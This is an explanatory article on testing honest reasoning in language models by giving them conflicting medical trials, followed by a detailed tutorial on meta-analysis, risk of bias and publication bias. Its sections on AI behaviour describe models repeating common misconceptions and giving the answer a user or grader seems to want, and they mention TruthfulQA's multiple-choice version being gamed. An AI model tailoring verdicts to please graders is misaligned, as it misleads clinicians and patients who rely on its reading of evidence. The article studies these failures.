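# Aggregating conflicting studies as a test of honest AI reasoning

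## Why use conflicting studies to test whether an AI reasons honestly?

Studies of the same question often disagree, and medicine has developed methods for deciding what they support together. Reviewers who use these methods consider each study's precision, design and funding, whether anyone has repeated it, and what research went unpublished. Researchers now give language models the same task. It also tests their reasoning, because a model can produce a plausible verdict without weighing any of the studies.

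People with HIV sometimes develop cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the brain and the membranes around it. They need antiretroviral drugs against HIV, but starting those drugs can set off immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome (IRIS), in which the recovering immune system attacks the fungus and the patient gets worse, sometimes fatally. One trial found no significant difference in IRIS risk between starting the drugs within four weeks of the antifungal treatment and waiting longer. Another found a significantly higher risk with early treatment. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) gave both trials to a language model and asked whether the risk with early treatment was higher, lower or the same. The model noted the disagreement and answered "higher", whereas the human reviewers of the same two trials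 had concluded that they could not tell.

*Early versus delayed antiretroviral treatment in HIV-positive people with cryptococcal meningitis* (Eshun-Wilson, Okwen and colleagues, 2018) gives specific grounds for uncertainty about whether early treatment raises the risk of immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome (IRIS). It pooled two trials with 205 participants between them and found that the risk was 3.56 times as high under early treatment as under delayed treatment. But the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) ran from 0.51 to 25.02, so early treatment might halve the risk or multiply it by 25. In one trial, the people diagnosing IRIS knew which treatment each patient was getting, and IRIS is easy to misdiagnose even with a written definition.

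Polzak and colleagues also describe a case with the opposite error. Three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, and a model that read them answered "no difference". When the trials are pooled, survival to hospital discharge is higher with continuous compressions, at 14% against 11.6%. Each trial alone was too imprecise to show a gap of that size. Reviewers for Cochrane, the international non-profit that published both reviews, rated the pooled result as high-quality evidence, although the confidence interval for the ratio of the survival rates (1.01 to 1.46) only just excludes no effect.

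So caution was right for one set of trials and wrong for the other, and an AI that always hedged would get one of them wrong. Even within the HIV review, the right answer depends on the outcome. Eshun-Wilson and colleagues tentatively concluded from four trials and 294 people that early treatment may increase deaths. Clinicians already use AI tools to read the literature, as Polzak and colleagues point out, so either too much caution or too little could affect patients.

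### The reviewers' vocabulary

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign participants to treatments by chance, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck. In a *systematic review*, researchers find, appraise and combine all the research on a question, using rules they set in advance. Many systematic reviews include a *meta-analysis*, which statistically pools results from several studies and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones.

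*Risk of bias* is the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth, as the assessors' knowledge of the treatment may have done in the HIV trial. *Certainty of evidence* is a rating of how much confidence a pooled result deserves. Reviewers usually rate it with GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means they expect it to be far from the estimate. Eshun-Wilson and colleagues rated the IRIS result "very low". They deducted four levels, although the scale has only three below "high": two for the wide interval and the small number of IRIS cases, one for the assessors who knew the treatment, and one for the subjective diagnosis.

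### Why a model might repeat the common answer

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Usually they then train it further on feedback, rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. The prediction stage rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If a hundred pages repeat an exciting first trial and three report the later review that discredited it, the trial's result is the more likely continuation, and a model that has learned its training text well will tend to produce it.

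Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test for this worry. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health and law, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. Models say false things for different reasons. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned to multiply. But the largest GPT-3 also wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a superstition it had learned from its training text. Lin and colleagues call this an *imitative falsehood*, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. A bigger model should be better at multiplication but repeat superstitions more often.

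That is roughly what Lin and colleagues found. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful in their families. These scores alone do not establish imitation, because Lin and colleagues had chosen more than half of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, and GPT-3 may have failed some of the rest because of odd phrasing. They therefore changed one to three words in questions from the set to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these matched controls, and paraphrasing the original questions changed the results little. This is decent evidence for imitation, though Lin and colleagues acknowledged that some subtler weakness to do with meaning was harder to rule out.

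TruthfulQA's headline results describe models from 2021 and earlier, and its multiple-choice version has a flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) accepted that this could have inflated models' scores and introduced a replacement, which offers one true and one false answer, of similar length and format where possible. Evans, Chua and Lin thought the strongest model they tried on it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. The questions are still in use. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues) tested 12 open models on them in English and in professional translations into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and found that the models did best in English and worst in Basque.

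Even on a clean version of TruthfulQA, a high score would be hard to interpret because the benchmark supplies no evidence. Well-known misconceptions are widely debunked online, so a model may say that breaking a mirror doesn't affect anyone's luck simply because it is repeating what many web pages contain. To find out whether a model reasons from evidence, a tester has to give it evidence and check whether its answer depends on that evidence.

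### What honest reasoning means

Truthfulness also differs from honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. The paper favours truthfulness as a public standard because it avoids the need to settle what it means for a machine to believe something. A rule about honesty would also leave a loophole, since a system that gains by saying false things could come to believe them and pass every check. Because no system is always right, the paper proposes that AI should at least avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

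Nobody knows the answer to the IRIS question, so it is hard to judge a model's answer by whether it is true. Early treatment may well raise the risk. The model's answer of "higher" could therefore be correct and still be a bad inference from two weak trials. Honest reasoning concerns how the model reaches its answer. It has two properties, and experimenters can measure both without a theory of machine belief.

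- **The conclusion follows the evidence and its quality.** Experimenters compare the model's verdict with an expert one, or change the evidence and check that the verdict moves when it should and stays put when it should.
- **The stated reasons are the real ones.** Researchers call this match *faithfulness*. They test it by altering something that might influence the answer, then looking at whether the answer shifts and whether the explanation owns up to the cause.

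A model can reach the right conclusion without reasoning that supports it. In an earlier version of their paper, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) reproduce answers from DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model they tested. Asked whether antibiotics before breast cancer surgery reduce wound infections, DeepSeek V3 gave the reviewers' answer, "lower", as did only one other model. But its rationale listed some studies that found a benefit and some that didn't, suggested that the effect might depend on the type of operation, and did not pool their results. Polzak and colleagues comment that it is hard to tell whether the model reached its answer by intuition or luck.

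Competence is also separate from honesty. Another question asked how a cholera vaccine, with or without a booster dose, compares with placebo. DeepSeek V3 overlooked the placebo, compared two doses with three, and answered that the risk was higher, though the reviewers had found it lower. The model described its mistaken comparison in full in its rationale and misrepresented nothing, so this failure of reading comprehension shouldn't count against its honesty.

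The matched controls in TruthfulQA suggest a way to distinguish dishonest reasoning from incompetence, which is to test the skill by itself first. If a model can explain, when asked directly, why a subjective diagnosis is unreliable when the assessor knows the treatment, but then doesn't account for that flaw in its verdict, ignorance is a poor explanation. The failure could still be ordinary incompetence, because people and models both fail to apply rules they know, especially in long texts.

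### Other ways to reach a plausible verdict

There are at least four ways a model can reach a respectable answer without weighing the studies. The table applies each to the HIV trials and lists a change to the material that would reveal it.

| How the model gets its answer | What it would answer on IRIS | A change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the usual answer from training | Whatever most texts say about early treatment | Reverse the trials' results; the answer stays the same |
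| Counting documents (*vote counting*) | A tie, one trial against one | Add a tiny third trial on one side; the answer tips |
| Copying the conclusions of the studies' authors | "Higher", if it follows the firmer claim | Reword an abstract's last sentence but keep the numbers; the answer follows the wording |
| Giving the answer the user or grader seems to want | Whatever the question hints at, or a definite answer if graders like those | Have the user mention a hoped-for result; the answer follows the hint |
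| Weighing the evidence | "Uncertain" | None of the above tricks; larger trials and blinded assessors would make it firmer |

A single verdict can show that a model went wrong, but it rarely shows how. The model's actual answer, "higher", could have come from recall, copying, an attempt to please or plain inability. The CPR verdict is no more informative, since a model could reach "no difference" either by counting three non-significant trials or by copying their conclusions.

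An AI can please its grader without any bad intent. Evans and colleagues describe systems that choose, from the many coherent statements they could make, those that best fit some criterion. An AI that sells products, for example, would make the statements most likely to lead to a sale. Similarly, if raters prefer a confident answer to an admission that two small trials are inconclusive, training on their ratings pushes a model to answer confidently, whatever the trials show.

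### What systematic reviews offer a tester

The checks in the table are possible because systematic reviewers write down how they weighed the evidence. The footnotes in the HIV review record each deduction and the reason for it, so an experimenter knows which facts about the trials led to the verdict and can change them one at a time. Each such change is a *counterfactual edit*. If the experimenter edits the trial report to say that the assessors did not know who got which treatment, the model's confidence in the result should rise. If the edit multiplies the number of participants by ten, with the same proportions falling ill, the interval should narrow. Adding a second report of a trial that is already included should not change the answer. Since the rest of the text stays the same, a consistent shift in the model's answer must come from the edit.

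Reviews also contain expert answers to questions on which the studies conflict, and such answers take a long time to produce from scratch. Polzak and colleagues cite an average of 67 weeks for a systematic review. They turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, each with five possible answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. Much of the test lies in distinguishing the last three, which someone who merely skims for significant results would have trouble doing. "No difference" means that the reviewers concluded there was none, "uncertain effect" means that they analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means that they had too little to analyse.

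The reviewers can still be wrong. GRADE ratings involve judgement, and another careful team might have rated the IRIS evidence "low". Published reviews are also on the web, so a model may have been trained on their verdicts. A model that handles drug trials well may not do the same with studies of schools or economic policy, and most of the experiments so far come from medicine.

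## How are the results of conflicting studies combined?

Before reviewers can pool trials, they have to put every result on the same scale. They do this with an *effect size*, a number for how much difference a treatment made. For events such as deaths, the effect size is often a risk ratio, like the 3.56 in the HIV review. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference. For measurements such as pain scores, it is often a *standardised mean difference*, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average). The division lets reviewers combine trials that used different pain scales. A standardised mean difference of 0 means no difference, and 0.50 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

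A trial only estimates the effect, because a different sample of patients would have given a somewhat different number. The *standard error* is the typical size of that chance error, and halving it takes about four times as many people. A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. If the interval excludes "no difference", researchers call the result statistically significant.

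In an invented example, five trials test a treatment for chronic pain, and positive numbers mean more relief. Four small trials each find an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.89. One large trial finds an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04, which gives an interval from −0.06 to 0.10. These standard errors correspond to about 100 people in each small trial and about 2,500 in the large one.

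### Why vote counting fails

Four of the five trials had significant results, so a vote count favours the treatment 4 to 1. Cook and Leviton (1980) called this a "box count", in which the box with the most studies wins. The count gives a trial of 100 people the same weight as a trial of 2,500. It also ignores the size of the effect, so a trivial benefit counts as one vote, just as a huge one does.

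Vote counting can also miss a real effect. Suppose four other trials each find an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20. Each interval runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so no trial is significant and the vote is 4 to 0 against the treatment. But pooling the trials reduces the standard error to 0.10, and the combined interval of 0.10 to 0.50 excludes zero. Vote counting treats "not significant" as a vote for "no effect", even though each of these trials was compatible with both no effect and a large one. The three CPR trials described earlier followed the same pattern. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an open textbook, gives a starker case, in which a "non-significant" study found a larger effect than a "significant" one.

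McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, call vote counting by significance "unacceptable". One reason is that more evidence can make it worse. They cite a proof by Hedges and Vevea that its power (its chance of detecting a real effect) tends to zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. Suppose a treatment works, each trial has a 30% chance of a significant result, and the reviewer requires a majority of trials to be significant. The chance of a majority is about 16% with five trials but under 2% with 25, because the share of significant results tends to get closer to 30% as trials are added.

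Small studies are common outside medicine too. NYU DRI's *The Numbers that Drive Policy* argues that many samples in development economics are too small for a null result to be informative.

McKenzie and Brennan do allow a more limited count when study reports give only the direction of each effect. The reviewer ignores significance, counts how many estimates favour the treatment, and tests whether the split is more lopsided than coin flips would be expected to produce. All five pain trials favour the treatment, which gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that a split at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time if the treatment had no effect. This is weak evidence that the treatment has an effect, and it doesn't show how large the effect is. McKenzie and Brennan also point out that people often count votes without noticing when they write phrases such as "most studies found".

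### Weighting each study by its precision

Meta-analysis replaces the votes with a weighted average. The commonest weights are the *inverse-variance* weights, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) set out in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook. The variance of an estimate is its standard error squared, and a study's weight is 1 divided by that variance:

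pooled effect = Σ(weight × effect) / Σ(weight), where weight = 1/SE²

Σ means "add up over all the studies" and SE is the standard error. If the studies all measure the same thing, no other weights give a more precise pooled estimate. The calculation for the pain trials is as follows.

1. Each small trial has a weight of 1/0.20² = 25, and the large trial has a weight of 1/0.04² = 625. The total is 725.
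2. The weighted effects add up to (4 × 25 × 0.50) + (625 × 0.02) = 62.5.
3. The pooled effect is 62.5/725, or about 0.09.
4. Its standard error is 1/√725, or about 0.037, so the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16.

The large trial gets 86% of the weight, which is also its share of the patients. Four of the five studies favored the treatment, but the pooled estimate of its effect is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the interval barely excludes zero.

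Some reviews have gone wrong by not weighting the studies. In *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (1986), the statisticians DerSimonian and Laird reanalysed eight published reviews. One review had taken a plain average of six randomised trials of blood thinners after a heart attack and reported a 4.2 percentage point difference in death rates. Weighting the trials reduced the difference to 2.9 points, because some of the larger trials had found smaller effects.

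The calculation above is a *fixed-effect* meta-analysis. Statisticians usually justify its confidence interval by assuming that every study estimates the same true effect, so that the results differ only by chance. That is hard to believe of the pain trials, because the small trials' intervals start at 0.11 and the large trial's interval ends at 0.10.

### Measuring the disagreement

Reviewers call variation beyond what chance would produce *heterogeneity*. The standard test for it uses Cochran's Q, which adds up each study's squared distance from the pooled effect, multiplied by the study's weight:

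Q = Σ weight × (effect − pooled effect)²

Each small trial contributes 25 × (0.50 − 0.086)² = 4.28, which makes 17.12 for the four. The large trial has a much bigger weight but is much closer to the pooled effect, and it contributes 2.74. Q is the sum, about 19.9. If the trials differed only by chance, Q would average 4, one less than the number of studies, and would reach 19.9 about once in 2,000 sets of trials.

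If the test finds no heterogeneity, that is only weak evidence that the studies agree. Deeks and colleagues warn that the test often misses real heterogeneity when studies are few or small, as they usually are, so some reviewers use a significance threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.05. When there are very many studies, the test can detect differences too small to matter to any patient.

Most published meta-analyses also report *I-squared* (I²), the percentage of the variability in the results that is due to heterogeneity rather than chance:

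I² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) / Q

Reviewers set negative values of I² to zero. For the pain trials, I² is (19.9 − 4)/19.9, or about 80%. In the handbook's rough guide for randomised trials, 50% to 90% is "substantial" and 75% to 100% is "considerable", so 80% falls into both bands.

I² compares the variation between studies' results with the studies' own imprecision, so it rises as studies get bigger, as Higgins and López-López (2025) explain in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*. (Higgins was one of the two statisticians who proposed the index in 2002.) An I² of 80% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the effects vary a lot. Suppose each pain trial had recruited four times as many people and found the same effect as before. Q would quadruple and I² would climb to 95%, although the results would be no further apart. Rücker, Schwarzer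 and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, simulated bigger and bigger versions of the trials in a real meta-analysis. I² rose to nearly 100% while the estimated variance of the true effects stayed the same on average.

Typical I² values therefore depend on the kind of study. Higgins and López-López cite a median of 22% for Cochrane meta-analyses of trials with yes-or-no outcomes, measured as odds ratios, and 96.9% for meta-analyses of surveys of how common a condition is, because such surveys can be enormous. They also note that I² is unstable when there are few studies, and that the median health meta-analysis has three. I² also depends on how its components are estimated. For 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, different methods gave them values from 47% to 94%.

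### Letting the true effect vary

If the trials are not all estimating the same effect, reviewers can use a *random-effects* meta-analysis. DerSimonian and Laird proposed the version that became standard. They reanalysed nine sets of trials and found evidence of heterogeneity in five. Most of the original reviewers had pooled the results without checking for it.

In their model every trial has its own true effect, which may depend on its patients, its dose and how well the researchers ran it. These true effects are spread around an average. The variance of that spread is the *between-study variance*, now usually written τ² (tau-squared). DerSimonian and Laird estimate it from the amount by which Q exceeds its chance value:

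τ² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

Here w is a study's fixed-effect weight, and a negative result is again set to zero. For the pain trials, the numerator is 15.86. The squared weights add up to 393,125, so the denominator is 725 − 393,125/725, or about 182.8. That makes τ² about 0.087 and its square root, τ, about 0.29. τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, on the same scale as the effects, and I² is often mistaken for it.

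The reviewer then adds τ² to every study's own variance and recalculates the weights.

| | Each small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Effect (standard error) | 0.50 (0.20) | 0.02 (0.04) |
| Fixed-effect weight, 1/SE² | 25 | 625 |
| Share of the total | 3.4% | 86.2% |
| Random-effects weight, 1/(SE² + τ²) | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| Share of the total | 18.4% | 26.4% |

With the new weights, the pooled effect is 16.0/42.9, or about 0.37. Its standard error is about 0.15, and the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.67. The estimated benefit is about four times as large as the fixed-effect estimate from the same five trials.

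The estimate moves because the four small trials together now hold 74% of the weight, up from 14%. Adding 0.087 to each trial's variance roughly triples a small trial's variance, from 0.04 to 0.127, but multiplies the large trial's by 55, from 0.0016 to 0.088. If every trial has its own true effect, even a very large trial measures only one of those effects, however precisely. We therefore learn more about the average over many settings from several rough estimates in different settings than from one precise estimate in a single setting. As τ² grows, the weights approach equality, and the pooled effect approaches the plain average of the five results, 0.40.

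This reasoning works if the trials are a fair sample of the settings that matter, but works badly if the small trials exaggerate the effect. Small trials may be less careful, or the disappointing ones may not have been published. Deeks and colleagues warn that when small studies differ systematically from large ones for such reasons, a random-effects analysis makes the bias worse. DerSimonian and Laird acknowledged that their between-study variance includes both real differences in the treatment's effect and differences in how biased the studies are. No formula that uses only effects and standard errors can separate the two.

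There are other ways to estimate τ². Cochrane's review software now defaults to restricted maximum likelihood, which for the pain trials gives a τ² of about 0.052 instead of the original 0.087. The pooled effect hardly changes, going from 0.37 to 0.36, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.60. Deeks and colleagues report that across Cochrane meta-analyses, too, the choice of method can change the estimated heterogeneity substantially but seldom has much effect on the average.

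With two or three studies, the width of the interval becomes a serious problem because there are hardly any data for estimating τ². The ordinary interval treats the estimate of τ² as exact and tends to be too narrow. A common correction, the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, allows for the uncertainty but can make the interval too wide. For two studies, it replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 12.71. Deeks and colleagues show an example with three trials that all favour the treatment. The corrected interval runs from large benefit to large harm, while the ordinary one includes only benefit. They think the corrected interval is probably too wide and the ordinary one probably too narrow, and they advise reviewers to compare the two.

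### How much the effect might vary from place to place

The interval of 0.07 to 0.67 is for the average effect, and people often misread it as the range of effects that patients in different places can expect. With enough studies, the average can be known very precisely even when the effects themselves are all over the place. A *prediction interval* addresses the range directly, by estimating where the true effect in a new, similar study would fall:

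prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

In this formula, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that allows for the small number of studies (2.78 for five studies). For the pain trials, the result is 0.37 ± 0.92, or −0.55 to 1.29. So the treatment may help on average, but its effect in the next hospital could be anything from considerable harm to a very large benefit.

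That range is unreliable. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies and no clear link between a study's size and its result. The pain example has only five studies, and their sizes and results are clearly linked. The calculation also assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, but four identical results and one far below them don't look much like one.

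### Explaining why the small trials differ

A reviewer could report 0.09 or 0.37 for the pain treatment, and both would be calculated correctly. Deeks and colleagues don't recommend one model for every case. Many statisticians prefer random effects because a treatment is unlikely to work identically everywhere. Others prefer the fixed-effect estimate, which needs fewer assumptions, and interpret it as the typical effect in the included studies. The handbook does rule out using a heterogeneity test to choose between the models.

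It suggests planning both analyses and presenting the random-effects one if effects are unrelated to study size. If they are related, as in the pain trials, it describes both methods as problematic. Reviewers might then present both results or neither, or repeat the analysis without the small studies. In the pain trials, the result is 0.02 without the small studies and 0.50 without the large trial. Deeks and colleagues are wary of dropping a study because its result is out of line, since a reviewer can nearly always find something unusual about it as an excuse.

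The reviewer then needs to find out why the small trials' results differ from the large trial's. One way is *subgroup analysis*, which splits the studies by some characteristic and compares the pooled effects. The reviewer has to compare the effects directly, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another just because the second group contains less information. In the pain example, the small trials have a pooled effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, and the large trial has an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04. The difference of 0.48 is far too big to be chance, with a p-value below 1 in 100,000. Since the results of the four small trials agree perfectly, trial size accounts for all of the heterogeneity.

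That doesn't yet explain the conflict. Suppose the four small trials also enrolled patients in worse pain, gave twice the dose, followed people for six weeks instead of a year, and let patients know which treatment they were getting. Splitting the five trials by any of these features puts the same four on one side, so every split gives the same p-value. Some of these explanations would mean that the treatment works under the right conditions, and others that it only seemed to work, but we can't determine which is right from these five trials.

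More studies would help, but less than one might hope. Researchers randomly assign patients to treatments within a trial, but not to the trials themselves, so comparisons between trials have all the weaknesses of observational research. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, where a subgroup analysis might find that success depends strongly on the age of the sibling donor. The patient's own age probably matters instead, and siblings tend to be close in age.

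*Meta-regression* extends the idea to characteristics that come in degrees, such as dose. It fits a line relating the studies' effects to the characteristic, giving more weight to the more precise studies. In principle it can handle several characteristics at once, but there are rarely enough studies. The handbook advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and the usual rule of thumb is ten per characteristic. A meta-regression can also miss a relationship that is clear within every trial. If a drug works much better in younger people, but all the trials enrolled adults aged 18 to 60 with similar average ages, comparing the averages will not reveal the difference.

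Both methods make it easy to find false explanations, because studies differ in many ways and a reviewer who tests enough of these differences will find one that fits. Deeks and colleagues therefore want reviewers to choose a few characteristics before seeing the results, each for a scientific reason. They treat explanations that reviewers think of afterwards as hypotheses for future research, which generally don't belong in a review's conclusions.

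For the pain treatment, the conclusion depends on facts that the formulas leave out. If patients in the small trials knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own pain, the large trial's 0.02 is probably closer to the truth. If specialists delivered the treatment in the small trials, and half the patients in the large trial never turned up for it, 0.50 may be a fair estimate for people who actually receive it. If the reports show no relevant difference, the honest conclusion is that the effect is uncertain. A language model given only the trials' results could calculate every number in this example correctly but would have no grounds for choosing among these conclusions.

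## When should a study count for less?

The weights in a meta-analysis depend mainly on precision, so a large trial with a serious flaw still gets a large weight. Reviewers also judge what the formulas leave out, but they seldom lower a study's weight to reflect this. Nobody knows how far a given flaw shifted the result, and halving a biased trial's weight would shrink the bias without removing it. More often, reviewers pool the sounder studies separately and express less confidence if the conclusion depends on the weaker ones.

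### Flaws in randomised trials

Cochrane's tool for judging randomised trials is RoB 2 (short for "risk of bias"). Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, define bias as a systematic deviation from what a large, flawless randomised trial would find. They avoid the broader word "quality" because it can cover things that don't distort a result, such as whether the researchers calculated their sample size in advance. Reviewers assess five domains:

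- *Randomisation.* If the staff enrolling patients can foresee the next assignment, they may steer sicker patients into one group.
- *Deviations from the intended treatment.* Patients or carers who know the assignment may behave differently because of it, for example by seeking extra care. Researchers may also analyse patients in the wrong group.
- *Missing outcome data.* If patients drop out because a painkiller isn't working, those who remain make it look better than it is.
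- *Measurement of the outcome.* Assessors who know the treatment may see what they expect to see.
- *Selection of the reported result.* Researchers may measure pain on three scales and report the one that came out best.

In each domain, reviewers answer a few fairly factual questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewers can override if they give a reason. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five domain ratings, so careful randomisation cannot make up for a badly measured outcome. Several domains with "some concerns" can also lead to an overall rating of high risk.

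Some answers require background knowledge. Suppose an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and published it in a journal with a strict word limit, and the article doesn't explain how the unit generated the random sequence. Asked whether the sequence was random, Sterne and colleagues would answer "probably yes".

The rating applies to a single result, so two results from the same trial may deserve different ratings. In the HIV trial whose assessors knew each patient's treatment, that knowledge could easily have influenced a diagnosis of IRIS but hardly the recording of a death. Reviewers could therefore rate the measurement of IRIS as high risk and the measurement of deaths as low risk. Marking down every result from a trial because it was unblinded misapplies the tool.

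Human raters often disagree. Sterne and colleagues report that studies of the previous version, from 2008, found only moderate reliability, which is one reason they added the detailed questions. This disagreement also limits how closely we can expect a language model's ratings to match any one team's.

### Studies without random assignment

Many questions have no randomised trials, or only small ones, so reviewers turn to studies that compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who didn't. They can assess these studies with ROBINS-I, a tool from 2016. They first describe a "target trial", the randomised trial that the study in effect imitates, and then judge how far the study falls short of it.

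Four of the seven domains in ROBINS-I largely overlap with RoB 2: deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement and selective reporting. The other three deal with problems that random assignment largely prevents. The most important is *confounding*, in which something that affects the outcome also affects who gets the treatment. For example, doctors may prescribe a strong painkiller to the patients in the worst pain, and the drug will then seem to make pain worse. The second is the selection of participants. A study that recruits people who have already taken a drug for a year misses everyone who stopped because of side effects. The third is the misclassification of treatments, which can happen if patients who recovered remember their medicines differently from those who didn't.

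The ratings are low, moderate, serious and critical. "Low" means the result is about as trustworthy as one from a well-run randomised trial. Few studies earn it, because researchers can rarely rule out confounding. "Critical" means the study is too flawed to provide useful evidence, and reviewers generally leave it out of the pooled result.

A bigger sample does not reduce confounding. A database study of a million patients can have a tiny standard error and still be wrong, and inverse-variance weighting would give it far more weight than the trials in the analysis. This is a good reason to pool randomised and non-randomised studies separately.

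### Results that never reached a journal

Reviewers can judge only the studies they find. *Publication bias* arises when favourable results are published more often than others, and it is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. Antidepressants are an exception because, to get a drug approved in the United States, a company must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify its methods in advance and hand over the data, whatever the results.

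*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal literature. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and only three were published in a way that matched the FDA's judgement. A vote count of the published trials would therefore have been 48 to 3 in favour of the drugs, while a count of all the trials in the FDA's files would have been 38 to 36.

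Pooling the trials reduced the error but did not remove it. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the published reports and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs still beat placebo, but the published reports exaggerated their advantage by about a third. Missing trials account for more than half of the gap, since the FDA's figures for the published trials average 0.37. The rest came from how the articles reported the results. Nine of the 11 misleading articles left out the disappointing result on the outcome the researchers had originally chosen, and the other two played it down. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the unpublished trials were never submitted or whether journals rejected them.

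A trial can also be reported with *spin*, which makes a result look better than the data support. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 15 antidepressant trials whose journal articles reported the negative main result. Five of the abstracts still concluded that the treatment worked.

Reporting has since improved. An update with the same title, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, compared with about a tenth of the negative trials of the older drugs. The published results overstated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. So the age of a literature is a clue to how much may be missing from it, though this evidence comes from a single class of drugs.

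### Looking for gaps without the files

Most questions have no equivalent of the FDA's archive, so reviewers have to infer what is missing from the studies they have. They usually start with a *funnel plot*, which shows each study as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Small studies vary more by chance, so the dots should form an upside-down funnel, with the large studies close together at the top and the small ones spread evenly to both sides at the bottom. If small studies with disappointing results have gone unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

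Regression tests measure the lopsidedness. The best known, Egger's test, is equivalent to fitting a line that relates each study's effect to its standard error. A steep slope means that less precise studies report larger effects. Reviewers can also extend the line to a standard error of zero to estimate what a study of unlimited size would find. For the five pain trials, the line has a slope of 3 and reaches zero standard error at −0.10, so the correction turns a benefit into slight harm. This estimate is too unreliable to accept, because the line is fitted to only two distinct points and the usual advice is not to test for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies. The correction would also remove a real difference if, for example, the small trials had given a higher dose.

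In a *selection model*, the analyst assumes that a study's chance of publication depends on something such as its p-value or standard error, and then estimates what the full set of results looked like. If non-significant trials are a quarter as likely to be published as significant ones, each published non-significant trial has to represent about four. Published studies contain little information about how they were selected, so the answer can depend heavily on what the analyst assumes.

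The antidepressant trials are a rare case where these methods can be checked against a known answer. Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, analysed the published trials of all the drugs together. The funnel plot was severely lopsided, and a regression correction brought the average close to the FDA's figure. The methods did much worse on individual drugs, which are what reviewers usually want to know about. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, drew a separate funnel plot for each of 12 drugs and saw no asymmetry in any of them, even though almost a third of the trials were missing. Each plot showed only a few trials, and the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients, so there was no obvious gap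 among the small studies.

Trinquart and colleagues then corrected the published results by both methods. Averaged across the 12 drugs, the effects were as follows.

| Estimate | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Published trials, uncorrected | 0.42 |
| Published trials, selection model | 0.34 |
| Published trials, regression | 0.16 |
| All trials in the FDA's files | 0.31 |

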